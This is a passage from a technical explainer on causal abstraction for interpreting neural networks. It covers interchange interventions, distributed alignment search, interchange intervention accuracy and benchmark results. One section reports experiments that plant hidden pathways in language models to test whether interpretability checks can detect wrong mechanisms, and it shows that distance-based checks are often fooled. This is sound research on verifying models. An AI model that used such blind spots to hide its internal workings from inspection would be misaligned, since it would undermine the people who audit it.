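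2. Merge G1 and G2 into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, and do the same with G3 and G4. This leaves seven variables, as many as the circuit has, and loses no information.
3. Merge values. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 0, and (0, 0) becomes 1. For the output, 0 becomes "yes" and 0.01 becomes "no".

The third step discards information about which member of an unequal pair was larger. This does no harm, because the later layers use only the sum of the two units.

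Merging values can go wrong when later steps depend on the discarded information. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units are Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and Y3 = x1 + x2, and it outputs half the sum of the three. They drop Y3, merge Y1 and Y2, and then keep only whether x1 ≥ x2. The simplified model outputs x1 if so and x2 otherwise.

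The paper presents the simplified model as a constructive abstraction, but it matches the network only on ordinary runs, not under all interventions. If the inputs are 1 and 5 and we force Y1 and Y2 to 3 and 0, the values they have for the inputs 4 and 1, the network outputs (3 + 0 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The same intervention in the simplified model makes the answer yes, so the output is 1. The outputs differ because the network uses the difference between the numbers, while the simplified model records only which is larger.

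Philosophers also ask how far to merge values. Geiger and colleagues cite Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that the crimson caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A model that merges all shades of red into one value identifies the cause better than one that distinguishes them.

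Program analysts have merged values since the 1970s in a method called abstract interpretation. For example, an analyser might record only whether each number in a program is negative, zero or positive. Geiger and colleagues describe the method as a special case of constructive abstraction, in which the models have no cycles and each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level one.

A model that keeps only the signs of numbers can represent multiplication exactly, because the signs of −3 and 5 are enough to determine the sign of −3 × 5. It can't represent addition exactly, because −3 + 5 is positive and −5 + 3 is negative, although both add a negative number and a positive one. An analyser can still answer "any sign" for such sums, which is safe but not very informative. That answer doesn't satisfy the equation for exact transformation, which requires a definite match.

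### When the match is only approximate

The equation holds only if every intervention succeeds. Trained networks will rarely meet that standard. They usually get some inputs wrong, so an algorithm that always gives the right answer can't match them exactly. Their units may also have slightly different activations in cases that the algorithm treats as identical, and the difference may affect later layers.

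Other sciences have the same problem. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use a model of the Pacific climate that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to a few high-level states, including one that corresponds to El Niño. Its predictions of how wind affects temperature are useful but inexact. Beckers et al. measure a model's inexactness by computing both sides of the equation and taking the distance between the results. The model's score is the largest such distance across all allowed interventions and background conditions.

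They point out that the worst case may be irrelevant. For example, we could bring a room to an average of 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. They therefore also define a version that assigns a probability to each way of carrying out a high-level intervention and averages over them.

Geiger and colleagues generalise this into a definition that leaves three choices open:

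- a similarity measure, which compares the high-level states that the two routes produce
- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts
- a summary statistic, such as the average or the worst case, which turns the comparisons into one number

One example compares ordinary addition with a model that can handle only multiples of 10. To add 17 and 25, the simple model rounds both down and gets 10 + 20 = 30. The true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, so the model is off by 10. It gets 12 + 25 right, because the last digits don't carry. Of the 100 combinations of last digits, 45 carry. If all combinations are equally likely, the simple model has an average error of 4.5 and a worst error of 10, and it is exactly right 55% of the time.

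The choice of distribution can matter even more. If the thirteen-unit network receives whole numbers from 0 to 999 instead of 0 and 1, it gives the wrong result whenever both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other. For the input 900, 0, 1, 0, the output is 899 − 0.99 × 901 = 7.01, which means no when the correct answer is yes. If we draw the four numbers independently and at random, the network matches the circuit about 99.5% of the time. If we always choose neighbouring numbers for the second pair, such as 41 and 42, it matches only 36% of the time. A score of 99.5% means little unless we know which inputs and interventions it covers. Someone who needs a guarantee for safety reasons may want the worst case over some range of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues intend their definition to allow this.

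We could avoid approximation by changing the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. If we alter the circuit to make the same mistake, it describes the network exactly. They say that the network, strictly speaking, implements the altered circuit.

They still think the original circuit may explain the network better, partly because it is simpler. It also lets us say that the network got the pair wrong, whereas under the altered circuit the network correctly computed a slightly odd relation. A practical reason to agree with them is that we can make a poor hypothesis fit by adding an exception for every mismatch, and the list of exceptions will be of little help with inputs we haven't tried.

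### What a comparison of behaviour misses

A high score may also mean only that the outputs match. For example, LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions, fits a simpler model to the network's outputs on inputs similar to a given one. The simpler model counts as faithful if its outputs are close to the network's on such inputs.

Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fidelity is a case of approximate abstraction in which the network and the simpler model that explains it each have just two variables, an input and an output. The interventions set the input to nearby values, each with equal probability, and the summary statistic is the average distance between the two models' outputs. The simpler model may be a decision tree with a series of tests, but the comparison includes neither those tests nor the network's hidden layers. Two networks that behave identically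 therefore get the same explanation, even if they work in different ways.

LIME's developers present this as an advantage, since the method works on any model without access to its internals. For some questions, a model with two variables is also enough. CEBaB, a benchmark based on restaurant reviews, tests how well methods estimate the effect of a diner's experience on the star rating that a network predicts from the review. To study the effect of the food, Geiger and colleagues drop every variable except food quality and the predicted rating. The resulting model is an abstraction of the whole process, from the meal to the network's output.

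But we can't tell which algorithm a network uses from two variables alone. Both circuits for the pair-comparison task, the one with B1 and B2 and the one with D1 and D2, give the same answers as the thirteen-unit network on all 16 binary inputs. D1 has no effect on its circuit's output, so if D1 corresponded to G1 and G2, changing those units shouldn't affect the network's answer. But on the input 1, 0, 1, 0, changing them from (1, 0) to (0, 0) turns the answer from yes to no, so D1 doesn't correspond to them.

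## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values

We could check the thirteen-unit network against the pair-comparison circuit by hand because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose weights that a person can follow. Training doesn't produce such weights, so researchers test a proposed algorithm by experiment. The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, which swaps internal values between two runs:

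1. Write the algorithm as a causal model.
2. Choose an alignment between groups of the network's units and the algorithm's variables.
3. Run both models on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the internal values.
4. Run both models on the base again. This time, force one of the algorithm's variables to its value from the source run, and force the corresponding units to their activations from the source run.
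5. Compare the two outputs.

Suppose the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 1, 1, 0, 0. We swap B1, which corresponds to the units G1 and G2.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, the circuit's output | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) |
| G1, G2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| G3, G4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Y, the network's output | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |

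The swap changes both models' output for the pairs from "different relations" to "same relation". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each such match as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand which activations stand for B1 = 1. As Pîslar and colleagues point out, the input and the algorithm determine the meaning of a swapped state. The circuit sets B1 to 1 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0, so whatever G1 and G2 contain on that input counts as B1 = 1.

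### Scoring many swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested)

The small network has 16 possible binary inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to swap B1, another 256 to swap B2, and 4,096 to swap both from separate sources. The network's output matches the algorithm's in every case, so the IIA is 100%.

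The number of possible input combinations grows quickly with the number of sources. In a version of the task with three shapes instead of two numbers, Geiger and colleagues have 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations with two. A language model has too many possible input pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from randomly sampled inputs, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes.

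The estimate depends heavily on which base and source inputs we sample. Suppose we align D1, the unused comparison in the rival circuit, with G1 and G2. The rival then predicts that swapping D1 never changes the answer. In the network, the swap changes the answer whenever the first pair is equal in one input and unequal in the other, which is true of half of all combinations. The rival therefore has an IIA of 50%, although it is wrong about every swap that changes the network's answer. If we sampled only bases and sources that agree about the first pair, it would score 100%. Geiger and colleagues note that when the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just how often the two models' outputs agree.

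An average also doesn't show which inputs the algorithm fails on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tests, for each pair of inputs, whether swaps between them succeed for every variable in the algorithm. The results form a graph of inputs, which researchers can search for groups that the algorithm describes well. If an algorithm with an IIA of 80% fails only on inputs of one kind, researchers can revise it for those inputs.

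### Values spread over several units

When two values share the same units, as they often do in trained networks, swapping whole units for one value can disturb the other. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "and". It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

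- H1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
- H2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

The proposed algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, V1 and V2, and outputs "true" if both are 1. We align V1 with H1 and V2 with H2, then replace V1's value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1). Both variables are now 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". The corresponding swap in the network sets H1 to 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

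This is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of H1, and swapping H2 also fails only once. The IIA is therefore 94%, even though the alignment is wrong. That score is less impressive than it seems, because a network that always answered "false" would score 75% on the same swaps.

To find a better alignment, we rotate the hidden layer back by 20° and use the new coordinates as variables:

- R1 = 0.94H1 + 0.34H2
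- R2 = −0.34H1 + 0.94H2

R1 always equals x1, and R2 always equals x2. For the swap that failed, we take R1 from the source and R2 from the base, so both are 1. Rotating forward again gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". All 32 swaps now succeed.

### Operations that behave like hard interventions

Replacing H1 and H2 with R1 and R2 is a translation, which means it re-describes the model in new variables and can be reversed. To work out the new variables' mechanisms, we translate their current values back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result into the new variables. Geiger and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original.

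Forcing R1 to 1 is a hard intervention on the translated model, but it doesn't set either of the original units to a constant. H1 becomes 0.94 − 0.34R2 and H2 becomes 0.34 + 0.94R2, and R2 still depends on the values both units would have had without the intervention. To cover such cases, Geiger and colleagues define an interventional as any operation that takes a model's mechanisms and returns new ones. A hard intervention is the special case that returns a constant regardless of the old mechanism.

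Without further limits, an interventional could turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so it might not isolate any particular part. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that share two properties with hard interventions:

- Operations on different variables give the same result in either order.
- If two operations act on the same variable, only the later one has any effect.

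They call a set with the same structure as hard interventions an intervention algebra, and they prove that these two rules capture that structure. In any sequence of operations, we can delete each one that a later operation overrides and put the rest in a standard order. This leaves a list with at most one operation per variable, which is a hard intervention on a set of variables.

Assigning constants to variables in a program follows the same rules. The lines x = 6 and y = 3 can come in either order, and x = 6 overwrites an earlier x = 4. Setting the digits of a number also follows these rules. Changing the tens digit of 482 to 7 and the units digit to 5 gives 475 in either order, so we can treat the digits as separate variables even if a program stores the number in a single variable.

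Other operations break the rules. Reversing a test's outcome twice restores the original outcome, so the second operation doesn't override the first. Mixing the old coordinates (H1 and H2) with the new ones (R1 and R2) breaks the other rule, because the order of the interventions then changes the result. Suppose H1 and H2 are both 0. If we force H1 to 1 and then R1 to 0, we get H1 = 0.12 and H2 = −0.32. In the opposite order, we get H1 = 1 and H2 = 0. We can intervene on H1 and H2, or on R1 and R2, but we can't treat H1 and R1 as separate variables of one model.

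### Learning the rotation

Unlike in the "and" network, we usually don't know the right angle in a trained network, where a layer may have thousands of units. Earlier researchers had to search through possible groups of units by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced this search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent, the same method used to train the networks.

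Let h be the list of n activations in a layer. DAS multiplies h by an n × n orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles, to get new coordinates z = Qh. The researcher assigns the first few coordinates to one variable of the algorithm and the next few to another, and leaves the rest unassigned. The sets of coordinates describe perpendicular subspaces of the layer.

To swap a variable X from a source s into a base b, we compute

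ĥ = Qᵀ((I − D)Qh_b + DQh_s).

D is a matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to X and sets the others to 0, and I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the coordinates for X from the source and the others from the base. Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, then undoes the rotation. The network continues its run on b with ĥ in place of the original activations.

Each training example consists of a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap, and a label c, which is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The loss for N examples is

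loss(Q) = −(1/N) Σ log p(c_k | b_k, ĥ_k),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the label after swap k. Training adjusts Q to reduce this loss and leaves the network's weights alone. IIA can't guide the training directly, because it only counts matches and so usually stays the same when Q changes slightly.

The "and" network has only one angle to learn. For the swap that failed earlier, the label is "true", but the sum is 1.54 without rotation, below the threshold of 1.8, and 1.88 at the correct angle. In a layer with 4,096 units, even a single direction has 4,095 numbers to adjust, so DAS could fit the training swaps by accident. Researchers therefore measure IIA on swaps held out of training.

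Researchers also have to decide how many coordinates each variable gets. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each candidate size and choosing the one with the best results. If researchers use held-out swaps to make this choice, they need another set of swaps to score the result fairly. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids the manual search with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns a weight for each coordinate together with the rotation. The weight determines how much of the coordinate's value comes from the source.

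DAS allows only rotations and reflections. Sutter and colleagues also allow non-linear translations, which make matches much easier to find.

### Other methods in the same framework

Geiger and colleagues show that many other interpretability methods are also comparisons between a network and a simpler causal model.

Activation patching usually means an interchange intervention, though some researchers also use the term for ablations. Path patching limits the swap to chosen connections. The researcher first computes the value a receiving unit would have if only certain earlier units took their source values, then sets the receiving unit to that value in the base run.

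Mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of changing an input passes through a group of units. The entire effect passes through the group if an accurate high-level model of the network is a chain in which the input affects the group and only the group directly affects the output.

Ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros, averages, random noise or values from another input. The corresponding high-level model has an input, an output and a switch that indicates whether the component was ablated. Ablation can show that the network depends on a component, but not what the component's values represent.

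Causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm to decide which activations are interchangeable. It replaces activations that are irrelevant under the algorithm with values from random inputs, and replaces the others with values from inputs that give the corresponding variable the same value. If the algorithm is right, the network's performance should stay about the same. But causal scrubbing never changes the value of a variable in the algorithm, so it tests only changes that shouldn't matter and wouldn't include our swap of B1 from 0 to 1.

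A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, with only a few active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from them. In practice the reconstruction always has some error, so the features describe the layer only approximately. The autoencoder also doesn't provide an algorithm, so someone still has to work out which variable each feature might correspond to.

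Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a layer's activations to change the network's behaviour. Successful steering is weaker evidence about the algorithm than a successful swap, because the vector may point in a direction along which the activations never vary between inputs. Swapping along that direction would do nothing, since the base and source inputs always produce the same value there. Steering can therefore control a network without showing how it normally reaches its answers.

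### Rival algorithms that pass the same swaps

Even if every swap matches, another algorithm may fit equally well. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found an example in a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in only one word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 100%.

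They then split the matching part of the layer into two parts, one for each word's identity. Swapping both words' identities also swaps the relation between them, so the original test would have given the same result whether or not the network had already worked out the relation. Distinguishing these two hypotheses requires swapping one word's identity at a time, which the algorithm with only a relation variable can't describe.

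Geiger, Harding and Icard show that one of the two pair-comparison circuits is a translation of the other. The translation keeps D1 and replaces D2 with a variable that is 1 if D1 equals D2. Since D2 contains the final answer, this variable is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal, which makes it B2. A researcher who accepts every reversible re-description of the network may therefore be unable to tell the circuits apart by swapping. The permitted translations are part of the hypothesis, so researchers should specify them before the test.

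There is also no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. A high IIA therefore rules out only the rival algorithms that someone has thought of and that predict different outputs for the sampled swaps.

### One activation that needs two readings

We interpret a swapped-in state by the source input that produced it, so the same state can receive contradictory meanings. Suppose we align D2, which contains the rival circuit's whole answer, with units G3 and G4. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, both units are 0 and the correct answer is yes, so this state must represent D2 = 1. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, both units are again 0 but the answer is no, so the same state must represent D2 = 0.

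We can use each input as the source for a swap into the base 0, 0, 1, 0. Both swaps give the network the same two activations, and it outputs yes each time. The rival predicts yes for the first source and no for the second, so its second prediction is wrong. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction fails for such an alignment.

The failure is easy to see in a network with a few states. In a large trained network, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same activations, so the contradiction may never appear. A sufficiently intricate reading rule can then give two almost identical states different readings without violating the definition.

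### States the network never produces by itself

Combining internal values from two ordinary runs can produce a state that would not occur in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that, among most kinds of shape, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

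They also compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods: Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of activations. For all three, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than two natural samples differed from each other.

Some of these differences are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. Other differences can activate a part of the network that natural inputs never use, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Their example has four activations, h1 to h4, and three later units:

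- u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network assigns an input to class A if these units sum to more than 0. Each class has two natural states, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h1 to h4 | u1, u2, u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
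| Class B, first case | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the difference to the first class B state changes the answer to A, as intended. But it does so only through u3, which is 0 for every natural state, so the experiment doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

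Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point between natural class A states, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then 0 and the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the change. The test is imperfect because no natural input produces this midpoint either, and the network assigns it to B even though it is the average of two class A states.

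An unnatural state can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context input. After the intervention, the answer changes from A to C once the context value passes 0.75. For natural states, that threshold is at least 1.25. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss the difference.

The pathway that produces the result matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network normally runs, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the network.

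### Keeping swapped states natural

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss. Suppose that after a swap the layer should represent a sum of 9 and a count of 2. They average natural activations from runs in which the algorithm's variables have those values, and penalise the distance between the swapped state and this average.

With Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing IIA. In small artificial tasks, the penalty improved results when the rotation was trained on one set of classes and tested on another. But smaller differences from natural states don't rule out hidden pathways, and the penalty reduces harmless differences along with harmful ones.

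Another approach is to flag patched activations that are unusually far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures the distance from the average natural activation, relative to how much natural activations vary, and flags distances above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect on the output is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores.

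Both thresholds are questionable. For normally distributed activations with 100 dimensions, a typical natural state scores about 10 on this distance measure, so the first threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance. The second threshold would label many correct results as harmful, since a patch that changes the right variable should also have a large effect.

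In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such measures by adding hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks included choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". The added pathways respond only when an internal quantity exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts, so they don't affect the models' ordinary answers. Switching them off shows which interventions succeeded because of them.

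Distance from natural states was a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success that relied on a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, which is worse than guessing, and never above 0.62 on either task. The kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need larger changes.

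They got better results with a test that examines what happens after the swap. It runs the altered network again but keeps each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the network's preference for that answer mostly disappears, the answer depended on unnatural activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of their normal ranges.

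It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before applying the limits raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases. But unusual combinations remain an unsolved problem, as the score on the pronoun task was still only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the larger models, and 0.57 for GPT-2.

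The results for DAS are more worrying, because its training rewards any rotation that produces the right output. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kind of pathway. In 81–100% of DAS's successes, those pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. A high IIA in such a model is therefore almost no evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun. On verb agreement, that percentage was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

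In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal. With the penalty in place, DAS still succeeded on 17–41% of examples, and at least 92% of those successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. They haven't tried the penalty on larger models.

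Planted pathways show what could go wrong, but not how often it does in unmodified models. In those models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on units outside their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful interventions on verb agreement showed this dependence when DAS was barred from a few of the layer's main directions. Without a planted pathway to switch off, nobody can confirm that the mechanism was wrong in those cases.

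The low figure for standard interventions is evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that pushes units out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through unusual combinations of ordinary values. The check also covered only some of the units at the last position in the text, so it could have missed pathways elsewhere.

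## What tests on real and purpose-built networks have found

The first tests used networks trained for a single task. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the task was natural-language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed algorithm finds how the two sentences' adjectives relate and how their nouns relate, combines the results into a relation between the noun phrases, and continues until it has a relation between the whole sentences. Its causal model is a tree with one variable for each relation.

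The researchers reported the largest set of examples on which a variable matched perfectly, rather than an average. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and linked two of them if swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. They then looked for the largest group in which every pair was linked. In a network based on BERT, an early Google language model, parts of the tree matched on such groups. On one group, the fourth-layer activations above a single adjective encoded the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. A simpler network showed no such structure.

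Geiger, Wu and colleagues, who introduced DAS, trained a network on the pair-comparison task instead of setting its weights by hand. They found no group of whole units that matched the two intermediate comparisons, but they did find a match after rotating a hidden layer. A failed search among units is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use an algorithm.

*Interpretability at Scale* then applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether a price lay between two bounds. The algorithm that fit has two yes-or-no variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

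### How a language model keeps track of beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm with more steps on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each prompt contains a short story about two characters and ends with a question about what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does.

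The proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. Number the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance, so that Bob and beer are each "first" and Carla and coffee are each "second".
2. Next to each drink, store the numbers of its character and container.
3. When the question names a character and a container, find the drink stored with the same numbers and retrieve that drink's number.
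4. Use the drink's number to retrieve the word itself.

Steps 3 and 4 resemble the way a program follows a pointer to a stored value. The researchers call each of them a lookback.

To test the last step, they asked about Carla's container, so the correct answer was coffee. In the source story, Carla acts first and her drink is tea. They copied the activations at the end of the source prompt into the original run. If those activations already encode the word "tea", the answer should become tea. If they encode only the drink's position (first), the answer should become beer, the first drink in the original story.

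Swapping any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, and swapping layers after 56 changed it to tea in all 80 cases tested. Beer is not the right answer to either prompt, so a network that only copied the drink's name to the end of the prompt would not produce it. The change to beer is therefore better evidence for the algorithm than a swap that only transfers the source prompt's answer.

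Further swaps located the earlier steps:

| What the activations encode | Where in the text | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers of the character and container | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Those numbers, stored with the drink's number | The drink's name in the story | 33–38 |
| The number of the drink that answers the question | The end of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The drink's name | The end of the prompt | After 56 |

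In the first row's test, swapping the numbers of the characters and containers changes both the stored numbers and the numbers used to look up the answer. The two still match, so the algorithm predicts the same answer as before. The researchers therefore held the activations at the drinks' names fixed during the swap, so that only the lookup numbers changed. The answer then changed to the other drink, as predicted.

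They also added a sentence stating that one character can see the other. Swapping only that sentence's activations affected the answer in layers 10 to 23. Swapping only the activations of the later words, including the question, affected it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer was affected only when both were swapped. This fits another lookback, which fails if only one side of it changes. With only two characters, the experiment can't determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

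Many of these effects appeared when the researchers swapped whole activation vectors. These swaps need no training, so they avoid one danger of DAS, which can learn to exploit a hidden pathway. But every story came from a few templates, and the researchers used only stories on which the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also report results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-405B.

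### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Separate studies use different tasks and swaps, so their scores are hard to compare. The benchmark *MIB* fixes the tasks, algorithms and input pairs, and researchers try to find where a network represents a given variable. The benchmark excludes examples the network gets wrong.

For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct answer, from 1 to 4, then reads the letter printed there. The benchmark changes both the order of the answers and their letters between base and source. As in the story about beer and tea, swapping the two variables should therefore give different outputs. Swapping in the source's position should give the letter at that position in the base prompt, while swapping in the source's final answer should give the source's letter.

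Another task asks about a city's continent, country or language. Swapping the variable for a city's continent should change the answers to questions about its continent but not to questions about its language. Half of the tests require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same, so a swap with no effect would score about 50%.

The table gives the IIA in the best layer, as a percentage, for DAS and for a simpler method that swaps the whole activation vector.

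| Variable | Gemma-2 2B, DAS | Gemma-2 2B, whole vector | Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions about colours | 93 | 77 | 91 | 68 |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 88 | 74 | 84 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 85 | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 67 | 57 | 64 | 53 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 56 | 70 | 57 |
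| Carried digit in two-digit addition | 35 | 35 | 65 | 45 |

The position of the answer matches well, and the continent fairly well. The results for country and language are modest, because doing nothing would score about 50%. All these figures come from the most favourable layer. In both models, DAS averaged only 77% across layers for the position of the answer to the colour questions.

Addition gave the worst results. The algorithm is the one children learn at school, with a variable for whether the ones digits produce a carry. In one test, the base is 17 + 25, which carries, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Gemma's results were no better than chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Llama processes a two-digit number as one unit of text, while Gemma processes each digit separately,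 which may explain the difference.

The models may have no carry variable, since they can add without one, for example by combining an estimate of the sum with separate information about its last digit. Or they may represent the carry in a way that no rotation can isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organisers' report on a competition based on *MIB*, says that non-linear methods were substantially better than earlier methods at locating variables.

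However, *Parasite Features* reports false matches in two-digit addition and grammatical agreement, even with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In these matches, DAS combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, although the network doesn't normally use the first to control the second. A high score for the carried digit would therefore need further checks.

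The benchmark also compared DAS with sparse autoencoders. When used to locate the position of the answer to the colour questions in Gemma, DAS scored 93%, a selection of ordinary units scored 84%, and the best selection of autoencoder features scored 65%. Across the tasks, autoencoder features generally did no better than ordinary units. The comparison favours DAS in one respect, because DAS uses the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions, while the other two methods use them only to choose among existing features or units.

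### When no single algorithm fits every input

An intermediate IIA may mean that a network handles different inputs in different ways. Pîslar and colleagues studied this in their version of GPT-2 small, which adds three numbers. They wrote seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable was one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full sum. They used DAS to look for each variable in a 256-dimensional subspace of each of the 12 layers.

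Up to layer 4, the models whose variable was a single number matched well, so the network had probably not added anything yet. By layer 11, only the full sum matched. In the layers between, each of the other six models matched only partially. The full sum matched perfectly in every layer, but this shows only that the chosen subspace contains enough information to determine the output, whether or not the network has already done the addition.

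The researchers then combined the models. A combined model might add the first two numbers for some inputs and the last two for others, and use the full sum when neither fits. They measured a combined model's strength as the share of inputs for which it uses something other than the full sum. A model that uses the full sum for every input is always accurate but has a strength of zero.

In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when at least 90% of swaps had to succeed. The difference was also large in a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". One algorithm evaluates the part in brackets and then applies the outer "not", while another first rewrites the formula as "X or not Y". When every swap had to succeed, the single models in these comparisons covered at most about half of the 64 inputs, while two combinations covered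 75% and 88%.

Some of this improvement comes from the extra freedom to sort inputs into groups. The method chooses the groups using the same swaps it later scores, and it produces a list of inputs instead of a rule for sorting them. In the logic task, the output is only true or false, so many swaps will match by chance. A rule that assigned new inputs to the right group would be much stronger evidence that the network switches between algorithms.

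### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

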